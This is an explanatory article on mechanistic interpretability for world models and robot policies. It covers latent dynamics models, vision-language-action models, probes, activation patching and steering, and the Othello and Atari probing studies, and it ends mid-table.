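# Interpretability for world models and robotics

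## World models, robot policies and the tools for reading them

A world model is a neural network that predicts how an environment will change, usually given the actions of a robot or other agent. A robot policy turns a robot's observations, often together with a written instruction, into motor commands. Many recent policies are built from world models or from models that relate images to language. Interpretability researchers try to find out which of a network's internal numbers represent a position, a speed or an instruction, and whether the network's predictions or the robot's movements depend on those numbers.

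The idea of a world model is decades older than the neural networks now used to build one. According to Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*, the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested in 1943 that an organism might carry a small model of reality in its head and try out alternatives on it before acting. World models serve the same purpose in robotics, where a robot that can predict the result of a movement can reject a bad one without making it.

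### States, observations and predictions

A cart sits on a rail with a pole hinged to its top. A motor can push the cart left or right, and the task is to swing the pole upright and keep it there. Five numbers describe this system completely: the cart's position, the cosine and sine of the pole's angle, the cart's velocity and the pole's angular velocity. The angle takes two numbers because a plain angle jumps from 360 degrees back to zero. These five numbers make up the physical state $s_t$ at time step $t$, and the force on the cart is the action $a_t$. Given both, a simulator such as MuJoCo computes the next state from handwritten equations of motion. A researcher can read or set the true state in a simulator at any moment.

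A robot in a room has no such access and receives only observations $x_t$, such as camera images. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) makes the same distinction between a complete but hidden state and the partial view an agent receives. One image of the cart shows that the pole leans to the left, but it takes several images in a row to tell whether the pole is falling or rising.

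Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, write the environment as

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t), \qquad x_t = g(s_t),$$

where $f$ is the true dynamics and $g$ is the camera. A latent world model consists of two learned functions:

$$z_t = h(x_{\le t}, a_{<t}), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = \hat f(z_t, a_t).$$

The encoder $h$ compresses the observations so far and the earlier actions into a vector $z_t$, the latent state. The transition function $\hat f$ takes a latent state and an action and predicts the next latent state; the hat marks a prediction. Repeatedly feeding the output back into $\hat f$ with the next action produces a sequence called an imagined rollout. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call the agreement between this rollout and the latent states later inferred from real observations "latent rollout consistency".

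These formulas don't require the network to organise its latent state around the five numbers. The models that Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider ran on the cart and pole had between 192 and 1,536 unlabelled numbers in each latent state. The pole's angle may be stored in one of them, spread across hundreds, or missing.

The obvious training goal for a latent world model is to bring the predicted latent state $\hat z_{t+1}$ close to the one that the encoder computes from the next observation. But an encoder that gives the same vector for every image meets this goal perfectly, and its latent state holds no information. Researchers call this collapse. Every latent world model needs some additional way to prevent it, and the choice of method largely determines what information ends up in the latent state.

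### What the main families predict

DreamerV3, the model that Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, introduced, has to redraw its input. Its latent state has a recurrent part $d_t$, which serves as memory, and a random part $u_t$:

$$d_t = F(d_{t-1}, u_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad u_t \sim q(u_t \mid d_t, x_t), \qquad \hat u_t \sim p(\hat u_t \mid d_t).$$

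While observations arrive, the model samples $u_t$ using the memory and the current image. An imagined rollout has no image, so the model samples $\hat u_t$ using the memory alone. Other networks use the memory and the sample to reconstruct the image, predict the reward, and predict whether the episode (one run of the task) continues. Training the model to reconstruct the image keeps the pole's angle in the latent state, because the decoder needs the angle to reproduce the pole. A separate policy network then learns entirely from imagined rollouts.

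Hansen, Su and Wang (2023) leave out the redrawing in *TD-MPC2*, arguing that predicting raw observations far ahead is hard and does not necessarily lead to good control. They train the encoder and transition function to reduce errors in predicting the next latent state, the next reward and the total reward still to come. The cart's colour does not affect reward, so this training does little to make the model encode it. TD-MPC2 also chooses actions differently, by planning. It samples many sequences of actions, rolls each one out in latent space, scores the results by predicted reward, and shifts its sampling towards the best ones. After a few rounds it executes only the first action, then plans again.

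A third family, joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), predicts learned representations rather than images or rewards. The computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed the idea. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) hid patches in over a million hours of internet video and trained a network to predict the representations of those patches instead of their pixels. The target representations come from a second encoder, whose weights are a slow-moving average of the first encoder's, to help prevent collapse, in which the network learns to give every input the same representation. Assran and colleagues reason that a moving object's path is worth representing because it is predictable, unlike the exact position of every blade of grass.

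V-JEPA 2 by itself does not model actions, so Assran and colleagues froze its encoder and trained a transition function on top, using under 62 hours of robot-arm video and the arm's recorded positions. The resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC, plans by searching for the actions whose predicted outcome is closest to the representation of a photograph of the goal.

LeWM is a much smaller JEPA, with 15 million parameters, and learns its encoder and its transition function together from images and actions. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, give it a loss with two terms,

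$$\mathcal L = \lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z).$$

The second term penalises a batch of latent states $Z$ for departing from a Gaussian distribution in any direction. If the encoder's output is constant, the latent states have no spread and the penalty is large.

Other world models do not use a compact latent vector. In *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models*, Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret (2022) built IRIS, in which an encoder turns each frame into a short string of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, then predicts the next frame's tokens one at a time. In *Diffusion for World Modeling*, Alonso, Jelley and colleagues (2024) objected that such codes can lose small but important details, such as a distant traffic light. Their model, DIAMOND, produces the next frame by diffusion. It starts from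 random noise and removes the noise in steps, guided by a buffer of recent frames and actions, which is its only memory.

Large video generators are also world models in a looser sense. Google's Genie 3, for example, generates frames in real time as a user steers. World Labs classes such systems as renderers because they output what a viewer would see but no explicit state, and Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider exclude them from their definition of a world model. Researchers can still study these systems' activations, which are the numbers a network computes at a given layer for a given input.

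The families differ in where one can look for a latent state. The sizes in the first three rows come from Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's experiments.

| Model | Where to read | Size |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | The recurrent part, joined to the probabilities behind the random part | 512 + 1,024 numbers |
| TD-MPC2 | The encoder's output | 512 numbers |
| LeWM | The encoder's output, frame by frame; velocity needs several frames side by side | 192 numbers per frame |
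| V-JEPA 2-AC | A grid of vectors, one for each patch of the image | 16 × 16 × 1,408 numbers per frame |
| IRIS | A frame's tokens, or the transformer's activations | Depends on the layer |
| DIAMOND | No latent state as such; the activations of the denoising network, which also vary with the amount of noise | Depends on the layer |

### The same phrase in the debate about language models

"World model" can also mean something that a language model might contain. The claim is that a network trained to continue text, or lists of moves in the board game Othello, forms a coherent picture of a city or a board without being explicitly trained to model one. Quanta Magazine is sceptical, and describes a language model that gave nearly perfect directions around Manhattan without a consistent map of the streets. When researchers blocked 1% of the streets, its performance collapsed.

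That dispute is about whether a world model exists at all. DreamerV3 and LeWM do have one, because their designers built in a transition function that can be run. It is still unclear how much of the physical state that function keeps and how well its predictions follow the physics.

### Two kinds of robot policy

A vision-language-action model (VLA) begins as a vision-language model, which has learned from images and text to answer in words. Engineers then train it further on demonstrations to output movements. OpenVLA, an open example with 7 billion parameters, was trained on 970,000 robot demonstrations (*OpenVLA*, 2024). Its visual encoder turns the camera image into patch vectors, and a small projector maps these into the space where the language model, Llama 2, represents words. Llama 2 then processes the image vectors and an instruction such as "put eggplant into pot" as one sequence,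 and outputs seven numbers for the movement of the robot's hand and gripper.

A language model can output a robot movement as a string of seven tokens, one for each number that describes the movement. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) explains the method. For each number, the designers divide the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of its training values into 256 bins. These bins replace the 256 least-used tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary. A later variant in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) replaces the final layer with a small network that outputs continuous values directly.

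Many newer VLAs leave movement to a separate action head, which is called an action expert when it is a substantial network of its own. *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026) describes a common form, flow matching, in which the head starts from random numbers and predicts, step by step, which direction to shift them until they form a plausible command. The output is usually an action chunk, a short run of consecutive commands from a single call. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* credits Physical Intelligence's π0 with establishing the wider recipe of building a policy on a vision-language model. It names π0.5 as a refinement and NVIDIA's own GR00T among the followers. An investigator has to know which design a model uses, because in OpenVLA the instruction, the image and the movement all pass through the same layers, while a model with an action expert has a second network to examine,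 and a connection between the two.

World action models, or WAMs, start from a pretrained video model or world model and predict both the future scene and the robot's actions. NVIDIA, which builds several WAMs, argues that a vision-language model may recognize a red mug but must still learn from robot data how to turn words into movements, whereas a video model has already learned something about how scenes change. This is a hypothesis about which kind of pretraining transfers better. The Decoder's *World Action Models give robots the ability to simulate consequences*, which covers a survey by Fudan University and others, notes that no controlled study has compared the different WAM architectures under identical conditions.

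In symbols, let $c$ be the current image and instruction, $o$ the future frames and $a$ the actions. A WAM models their joint probability, which *WAMJET* (2026) splits into an imagined future followed by the actions that fit it:

$$p(o, a \mid c) = p(o \mid c)\; p(a \mid o, c).$$

In a cascaded WAM, a video generator produces the future frames, and a separate inverse-dynamics module works out which actions would lead from each frame to the next. A joint WAM generates frames and actions in one network. The difference, according to *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), is that in a joint WAM the error in predicting the world also shapes the weights that choose the actions, while a cascaded WAM passes only the finished frames to the inverse-dynamics module.

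These categories overlap, and sources apply them differently. *Is the Future Compatible?* (2026) uses Cosmos Policy as its example of joint prediction and LingBot-VA as its example of inverse dynamics, but calls DreamZero a hybrid because it trains jointly and then relies implicitly on inverse dynamics when it runs. The Decoder lists DreamZero among the joint models. *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026) counts the policy π0.7 as a world-action model because it predicts actions towards an image of the goal, whereas in The Decoder's account a world model only supplies imagined frames to an existing robot policy. For interpretability, the useful distinction is whether future frames and actions share the same activations.

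Generating video frames is slow. The Decoder reports that DreamZero makes about seven predictions per second, compared with around fifty for a traditional controller. To avoid this delay, Fast-WAM and GigaWorld-Policy, two joint designs that *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* describes, can train on frames and actions together and output only the actions at run time. There is then no predicted video to watch, and anything the policy predicts about the future exists only in its activations.

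### Four operations on a network's activations

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a network does in terms of its internal parts, by finding which activations carry which information and how later layers use it. Most of the work on world models and robots uses four operations, and the cart and pole can illustrate each one.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a latent state contains the pole's angular velocity. She runs the cart in a simulator for many episodes, recording each latent state $z$ along with the true velocity $v$. She then freezes the world model and fits a probe, a small model that predicts one from the other. A linear probe is just a weighted sum, $\hat v = w \cdot z + b$. Its usual score, on episodes that it has not seen, is

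$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (v - \hat v)^2}{\sum (v - \bar v)^2},$$

where $\bar v$ is the mean. A perfect probe scores 1, one that always guesses the mean scores 0, and a worse one goes negative. Linear probes are the default because a more powerful probe may work the quantity out for itself from other information in the latent state. Even a high score, once it has beaten controls such as shuffled labels, only establishes that the information is there. The network may never use it.

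Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information held at a particular place in it. It needs two runs, such as one in which the pole leans left and one in which it leans right. The researcher records the activations at that place in the second run, then repeats the first run, replacing the activations there with the recorded values. If the controller now pushes the cart as it did in the second run, the push depends on information at that place. If nothing changes, the result is less conclusive, because the network may hold another copy of the information elsewhere. In a robot that takes a new image at every step, the effect of a single overwrite may also fade, so some researchers repeat the overwrite throughout the episode, which is called injection.

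Researchers can also change activations without copying them from a second run. Steering adds a chosen vector, $z' = z + \alpha v$, where $v$ is now a direction in activation space and $\alpha$ sets the strength. It can also clamp chosen units to a fixed value. The direction can come from a probe's weights, or from the difference between average activations in two sets of episodes, such as those with a fast cart and those with a slow one. If adding the "fast" direction speeds up the cart, the researcher has a way to control behaviour as well as evidence about the mechanism. However, a large $\alpha$ can push activations into a region that never occurred in training, where almost any vector would disturb the network, so it is sensible to compare the result with the effect of a random vector of the same length.

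All of this presupposes that somebody has thought of angular velocity, or speed, as a thing to look for. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, starts without a list. It is a second network that rewrites each activation vector $z$ as a combination of features from a large learned dictionary, and in its basic form it computes

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e z + b_e), \qquad \tilde z = W_d c + b_d,$$

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises $\lVert z - \tilde z \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert c \rVert_1$: the first term asks for an accurate copy, the second for few active features. Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature. The researcher looks up the moments at which a feature is most active and guesses at its meaning, "pole close to upright" perhaps, then clamps the feature and watches whether the cart behaves accordingly. The dictionary depends on its size and on $\lambda$, so a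 different setting may split one feature into several, and the part of $z$ that the copy misses stays unexplained.

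## Why physical and simulated settings suit mechanistic study

There are six reasons to apply mechanistic methods to world models and robot policies: labels are exact, changes can be controlled, the equations are known, outcomes can be measured, experiments are easy to repeat, and robots can do physical harm. Anyone with the simulator can print the state of a cart and pole, for example, to get exact labels. Honesty in a language model lacks most of these advantages, and researchers often have to argue about what such a concept means before looking for it.

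### Labels, controlled changes and equations

A probe needs labels, and a simulator supplies exact ones. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider recorded 1,000 episodes of 100 steps for each of three simulated systems (the cart and pole, a pendulum and a two-jointed arm called Reacher), using random actions to cover a wide range of states. They paired each latent state with the simulator's positions and velocities, so they could report a probe's error in physical units such as radians per second.

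Honesty can't be read out directly the way the physical state of a simulator can. Researchers can often check whether a sentence is true, but honesty also depends on what the model internally treats as true, which is what they are trying to find out. They usually use a proxy, such as whether the prompt told the model to lie, and their probe may then learn to detect the instruction instead of honesty.

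A simulator also lets a researcher change one variable and hold the others fixed. She can start three episodes with the cart in the same place and the pole at the same angle, differing only in angular velocity. The first image is identical in all three, so any difference in the latent state must come from later images, and she can count how many images the model needs before a probe can read the velocity. The other variables stay matched only for an instant, because the pole's motion soon moves the cart as well. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider applied the same kind of control to the models' inputs instead of the scene. In one experiment they added the true velocities to the visual representation of models trained on images. In another they passed the true state through up to three fixed, invertible scrambling layers before the encoder received it, without changing the dynamics. In a study of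 honesty, by contrast, changing a prompt from "tell the truth" to "lie" also changes the wording, and probably the tone and length of the answer.

The equations of motion are known too. If the pole's weight sits at its tip, a distance $l$ from the hinge, and nothing rubs, then its angle $\theta$ from upright obeys

$$l\,\ddot\theta = g\sin\theta - \ddot x\cos\theta,$$

where $\ddot\theta$ is the pole's angular acceleration, $\ddot x$ is the cart's acceleration and $g$ is gravity. Gravity tips the pole over, and accelerating the cart towards the lean brings it back. This gives a researcher candidate algorithms to look for. A network might compute something like the product $\ddot x\cos\theta$, in which case some activations should track it. It might instead have a separate rough rule for each region of states, or interpolate between training examples, and then its predictions would probably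 fail for pushes stronger than any in training. Whatever she finds explains the network, whether or not the network has the physics right.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider make more limited use of the known dynamics, as a reference for comparison. They replaced the learned transition function with the simulator, added controlled amounts of noise, and measured how the controller's reward fell. They did not test which algorithm a trained network runs, which known dynamics might also allow.

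Together, the three premises let a researcher check an intervention against a numerical prediction. Suppose she has found a direction in latent space that encodes angular velocity and raises its value by one radian per second. The cart-and-pole simulation advances 0.02 seconds per step, so the predicted angle one step later should grow by about 0.02 radians. If it grows by 0.005, the transition function uses the quantity but gets the physics wrong. Researchers have no comparable figure for how much more truthful a similar intervention should make a chatbot's next sentence.

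### Outcomes, repetition and harm

Researchers can measure an intervention's effect on a robot by how far the robot moves or whether it finishes its task. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, picked out units inside OpenVLA that they associated with words such as "fast" and "slow", clamped them to a fixed value, and recorded how far the robot's hand moved. The "fast" units produced about 28% more displacement on average than the "slow" ones. By contrast, an attempt to steer honesty needs a person or another model to grade the answers, and a confident tone can sway the grader. Displacement can also mislead, because it increases when the hand wanders, so it helps to record task success as well.

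Simulated episodes are easy to repeat. Häon and colleagues tested each setting on ten tasks with ten episodes per task, and fixed the random seeds so that they could compare runs with and without the intervention precisely. This is an advantage over physical robots, though not over language models, whose prompts are even easier to rerun. Before testing a physical arm, the same team had to collect 75 demonstrations for one task and 120 for another. Easy repetition also makes very small effects statistically significant. All ten matched comparisons between "fast" and "slow" units passed at $p < 0.001$, yet the standardised effect sizes ranged from roughly zero to 1.4, so it is better to look at the distances before the p-values.

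The risk of harm is a reason to do this work, but it doesn't make the work easier. Häon and colleagues point out that engineers used to certify a factory robot for one task, whereas they will place robots built on VLAs in unfamiliar surroundings and expect them to behave well immediately. A robot arm can injure a person directly, while a chatbot's false statement usually does damage only after someone acts on it. But researchers can't read a physical arm's true state directly or easily run thousands of episodes on it, as they can in a simulator, and findings from the simulator may not carry over to the physical arm.

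### The network need not share our variables

Exact labels give the researcher the true state of the cart but don't show which information the network keeps. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) makes the general point that models may represent different parts of the world at different levels of abstraction, depending on what helps prediction and decisions. A controller that swings the pole up, for example, can rely largely on the pole's energy, a single number that combines its height and speed. If a network held only this energy, a probe for speed, ignoring direction, would still score well above zero, because fast poles tend to have more energy. The researcher might then wrongly report that the network represents speed.

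Even a network that keeps the whole state may write it differently. Let $\phi$ be any invertible map, and let the network store $z = \phi(s)$ in place of the state $s$. If its transition function is

$$\hat f(z, a) = \phi\big(f(\phi^{-1}(z), a)\big),$$

then it undoes the map, applies the true dynamics $f$ and applies the map again. Its predictions are perfect at every step, whatever $\phi$ is. The network could store a ball's motion as horizontal and vertical velocity, as speed and direction (some video models appear to favour this polar form), or as a scramble of all the variables for which no textbook has a name. These versions contain the same information, and no test of the model's final predictions can tell them apart.

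The choice of $\phi$ strongly affects what a probe can recover. If $\phi$ only rotates or stretches the axes, a linear probe still recovers every variable, although no single unit represents any of them. A nonlinear $\phi$ is harder to decode. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider built a cart-pole model that used the simulator's exact transitions but deliberately scrambled the state with an invertible nonlinear mix. Even with no noise added, a linear probe did poorly, while a nonlinear probe recovered the state with an $R^2$ of 1. A low linear score therefore cannot show that a quantity is missing. Switching to a nonlinear probe doesn't solve the problem, because the probe may compute the quantity itself instead of reading it from the model. Their mix was artificial, and trained networks may learn coordinates that are easier to decode, but the simulator's labels alone cannot guarantee this.

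*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, a speculative forum post about much more advanced AI, argues that a system's knowledge of the world needs a stable format because many parts of the system must read it. The system's values and rules of thumb face less of this pressure and could be disorganized. The post also expresses the hope that researchers could work out the format once and then read all the knowledge at the same time. DreamerV3 fits the first step of this argument, because its decoder, reward predictor and policy all read one latent state. But a format can be consistent and still be too scrambled for researchers to read easily. The post acknowledges evidence from language models against a consistent format. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, a model talks about the tower as if it stood there, but does not mention it when the subject is Rome.

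### What a capable agent must have learned

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that is good at enough different goals must have a model of its environment. They count any sufficiently accurate estimate of the environment's transition probabilities as a world model, whether or not the agent has a separate network for making predictions. Such agents therefore cannot do without a model, even though the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can come from reacting to it.

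The theorem assumes an environment with a finite set of states, at least two actions, and rules that never change. Some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other, and the agent observes the state in full. The agent is a deterministic policy that receives a goal and the history so far. A goal is either a chain of up to $n$ sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then taking a certain action, or a choice between several chains. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible, where $\delta$ is its failure rate.

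The proof works by offering the agent a choice. Suppose the states of the cart and pole are divided into a finite number of cells, and an unreliable motor makes the outcome of each push uncertain. The researcher wants to know the probability that a push to the left, from a particular lean, brings the pole upright. She gives the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. Both require it to return to that lean and try the push ten times, but the pole must come upright at most $r$ times in one and more than $r$ times in the other. Each also requires a different first move, which reveals the agent's choice.

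A competent agent picks the likelier alternative. If the push works 70% of the time, the chance of at most six successes in ten is 35%, and the chance of at most seven is 62%. The agent therefore switches as $r$ goes from six to seven, which gives an estimate of seven out of ten, or 0.7. The researcher needs to see only the agent's first move for each value of $r$, not any pushes or activations.

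Writing $P$ for the true probability and $\hat P$ for the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P = 0.7$, a failure rate of 10% and chains of 101 sub-goals, the error is at most about 0.07. The estimate improves as the agent handles longer chains, even if it fails often. For rare events, the error can be large relative to the probability itself, so a capable agent need not have learned those probabilities accurately. This matters for a robot, where the rare event may be a dropped knife. The theorem does not cover agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues construct an optimal agent of this kind whose choices give no information about the probabilities.

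They also tried the extraction on a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

For mechanistic study, the result guarantees that the information is somewhere in the network, because the policy is computed from the activations, but it doesn't show where. The proof treats the agent as a black box, so the theorem still holds if the internal coordinates are scrambled in a way that preserves the policy. Even an enormous lookup table from histories and goals to actions would satisfy it, without containing a transition function that anyone could run. Richens and colleagues stress that they prove the model exists but don't prove that the agent plans with it.

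They also warn that arguments from interventions may be circular. Researchers sometimes conclude that an agent has a world model because it acts sensibly for the edited situation after they edit its internal representation. But expecting sensible behaviour after such an edit already comes close to assuming a causal world model. The warning applies less to the narrower claim that a particular set of activations controls a particular movement.

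A robot with a camera does not observe the full state, so the original theorem does not cover it. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that have partial views or act partly at random, as long as the failure rate is below one half. The extended result holds even when every state looks identical to the agent, because the goals still refer to the true states. The best strategy for the goals in the proof is to choose a first move and then act at random, so an agent can succeed without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred to observations instead, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world. The theorem is therefore weaker evidence that camera-based policies contain world models than its title suggests.

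### Recovering the dynamics from an agent's values

Many agents learn more than a choice of action. They also estimate a Q-value, the total future reward to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ while pursuing goal $g$, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, use these estimates to recover the transitions. The Q-values should satisfy

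$$Q(s,a,g) = \mathbb E_{s' \sim P(s,a)}\big[\,r(s',g) + \gamma V(s',g)\,\big],$$

where $r$ is the reward for reaching the next state $s'$ and $V$ is the value of being there. Ordinary Q-learning adjusts $Q$ to fit the environment. Letcher and colleagues hold $Q$ fixed and adjust a candidate transition model $P$ until the equation holds as nearly as possible, a procedure they call P-learning.

With one goal, several transition models may fit equally well. If an agent's only goal is to leave a maze, the value of a square depends on its distance from the exit, so two squares at the same distance are indistinguishable. Additional goals distinguish such squares. Letcher and colleagues prove that in a finite environment with random transitions, the model is unique for almost any choice of rewards when there are at least as many goals as states. Deterministic finite environments typically need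 only one goal.

They also tested continuous systems, including Reacher, where they trained the agent on only four target positions for the fingertip. The extracted model predicted the next state with a normalised squared error of 0.00012, even though the Q-values had an error of 0.57. Policies trained entirely inside the extracted model could reach chosen joint velocities almost optimally, although the original agent had been rewarded only for positions. The large gap between the two errors raises a concern that applies to any powerful probe, which is that some of the accuracy may come from the network that P-learning fits.

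The study shows that an agent trained on few goals can hold information about the dynamics well beyond those goals. It does not solve the problem of coordinates, because the researchers chose the variables. The agent's Q-function took joint angles and velocities as inputs, and P-learning returned a transition model in those same variables. Letcher and colleagues also leave out partially observed environments, and their method needs Q-values, which a policy trained only to imitate demonstrations does not provide.

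### Tools for actions and imagined futures

To find the format, researchers must read and edit activations, and most software for doing so assumes a language model. TransformerLens, a widely used library, names every internal activation of a transformer so that researchers can record or overwrite it. It has no built-in way to represent a robot's action, a step of the environment or an imagined rollout. In *One Lens, Many Worlds*, Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers therefore rewrite the same analyses for each new world model, and they offer an open-source library, WorldModelLens, to avoid this repetition.

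The library connects to each model through an adapter, which must provide four functions:

- encoding an observation into a latent state
- advancing the latent state, with or without an action
- supplying an initial state
- drawing a sample where the latent state has a random part

Five further functions are optional: reconstructing the observation, predicting the reward, predicting whether the episode continues, choosing an action and estimating value. The adapter declares which of these the model has, whether the model takes actions and whether it learned from rewards. Challagundla and colleagues call this a capability-typed interface. An analysis uses the declaration to skip missing functions, so the same patching code can run on DreamerV3, which has all five, and on a model that has none.

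Two operations go beyond the usual language-model tools. One starts an imagined rollout from any chosen state and records the activations at each step. The other, intervention replay, reruns a recorded episode while overwriting chosen activations and measures how the model's predicted future changes. For the cart and pole, a researcher could change the latent angular velocity at step 5, keep the actions the same, and read the predicted angle at step 20, then make the same change in the simulator and compare the two angles.

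The library's standard patching score measures how far a patch moves an outcome from its value in a corrupted run back to its value in a clean run, as a fraction limited to between 0 and 1. If the predicted angle is 10 degrees in the clean run and 2 degrees in the corrupted run, a patch that produces 8 degrees scores 0.75. A patch that produces 20 degrees scores 1, the same as a perfect restoration. In physical settings the raw angle is also available, and it is more informative because it shows the overshoot.

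There is still little evidence that the library works across models. Challagundla and colleagues demonstrate it in depth only on I-JEPA, an image model that takes no actions, so this demonstration does not test the features that matter most for robots. They compared the image patches that I-JEPA's predictor attends to with those that an attribution method marks as important, and found no reliable agreement in three of its four layers. Some of the library's adapters rebuild a model's architecture without loading its published weights. The overhead is about 12% per step when the tools are idle, but recording every activation takes nearly seven times as long as running the model alone, so full recording is practical only offline.

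A shared interface also does not align the models' internal coordinates. The same code can fit a probe for angular velocity to DreamerV3 and to TD-MPC2, but the direction it finds in one model has no meaning in the other. Researchers have to test each model separately to learn whether its later computations use the direction found there.

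## Locating a physical quantity and testing whether the model uses it

To show that a world model tracks a ball, a researcher needs both a probe that reads the ball's position and an intervention that changes the ball's predicted position. The probe needs controls as much as the intervention does, because it can score well even on an untrained network.

### Origins in a board game

Researchers developed much of this method on the board game Othello, in which two players place black or white discs on an 8×8 board and each move flips the opposing discs it encloses. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million lists of random legal moves. The model received only the names of squares, yet its top prediction was an illegal move just 0.01% of the time.

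Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer. A probe with one hidden layer got 1.7% wrong at the best layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained copy of the network. Li and colleagues concluded that the model stored the board in a nonlinear form.

The difficulty came from the choice of variable. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to predict whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than its colour, and accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%. Let $m$ be $+1$ for a disc of the player whose turn it is and $-1$ for an opponent's disc, and let $p$ be $+1$ on black's turns and $-1$ on white's. The disc's colour is then $m \times p$ ($+1$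 for black, $-1$ for white), and no weighted sum of $m$ and $p$ equals their product. Colour will therefore seem to be encoded nonlinearly even if the network represents both $m$ and $p$ linearly.

Both teams then edited the model's representation of the board. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe decoded a position with one square changed, and then had the model predict the next move. They compared its predictions with the legal moves in the edited position, counting both the illegal moves it proposed and the legal ones it missed. The unedited model made 2.68 errors per case and the edited one 0.12. On boards that no legal game can reach, errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Nanda and colleagues reduced errors to 0.10 simply by adding a probe direction to the activations at each layer.

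*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the search for a representation of the board in seven language models and reported accuracies of up to 99%. But the edits are more persuasive evidence, because the rules of the game determine exactly what the model should do after each one. A physics simulator can provide an equally exact answer for edits to a physical quantity.

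### From frames to a probe

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, applied the method to IRIS and DIAMOND, trained on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. Zhang collected 10,000 frames per game and labeled each one using the console's 128 bytes of memory. Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, had used annotated program code to identify which bytes represent the ball, the paddle and other quantities in 22 games.

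What a probe can learn depends on which controller generates the recorded episodes. In the cart-and-pole task, a skilled controller keeps the pole nearly upright, so its episodes contain few large angles for a probe to learn from. Anand and colleagues recorded both a random agent and a trained agent that took a random action a fifth of the time. They also dropped quantities that hardly varied and made sure no frame appeared in both the training and test data.

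The researcher then freezes the network, runs it on every frame and saves the activations at each layer. Write $h_i$ for the activations of one layer on frame $i$ (a vector here, not the encoder function) and $y_i$ for the true position of the ball. Ridge regression finds the weights $w$ and offset $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} (y_i - w \cdot h_i - b)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2 .$$

If $H$ holds the activations with one frame per row, and both $H$ and $y$ have their means subtracted, the solution is

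$$w = (H^\top H + \lambda I)^{-1} H^\top y .$$

The penalty $\lambda$ keeps the probe's weights small. A layer can contain thousands of highly correlated activations, and without a penalty the probe can combine them with huge weights that fit chance patterns in the training frames. Zhang sets $\lambda = 1$, while *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) uses $\lambda = 10^{-6}$ and trains on 50,000 latent states. The effect of a given $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the activations and the number of frames, so tuning $\lambda$ for each layer on separate validation data is safer than copying either value.

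Zhang fits one probe for each layer and quantity and scores it by five-fold cross-validation, training on four fifths of the frames, computing $R^2$ on the rest, and repeating until each fifth has been tested. Neighbouring frames of a game are almost identical, so if the folds mix frames at random, the probe is trained on near-copies of its test frames. *PhyLatent* (2026) avoids this by assigning whole episodes to either training or testing, in a 70/30 split. Zhang does not report whether each episode stays within one fold.

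A probe's score also depends on how much data it is trained on. In *PhyLatent*, a probe for the physical state in a simulated cube task reaches an $R^2$ of 0.27 on LeWM's latent states when trained on 1% of the available data, and 0.74 on the same latent states when trained on all of it. For a variant of LeWM whose training includes physical quantities, the probe's $R^2$ rises from 0.61 to 0.87, so the variant's lead over LeWM shrinks from 0.34 to 0.13. Anyone comparing $R^2$ values between two papers should first check how much data the probes were trained on.

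### What the Breakout scores mean

These are Zhang's $R^2$ values for Breakout, taken at the best layer of each model. The nonlinear probe is a small network with hidden layers.

| Input to the probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.52 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
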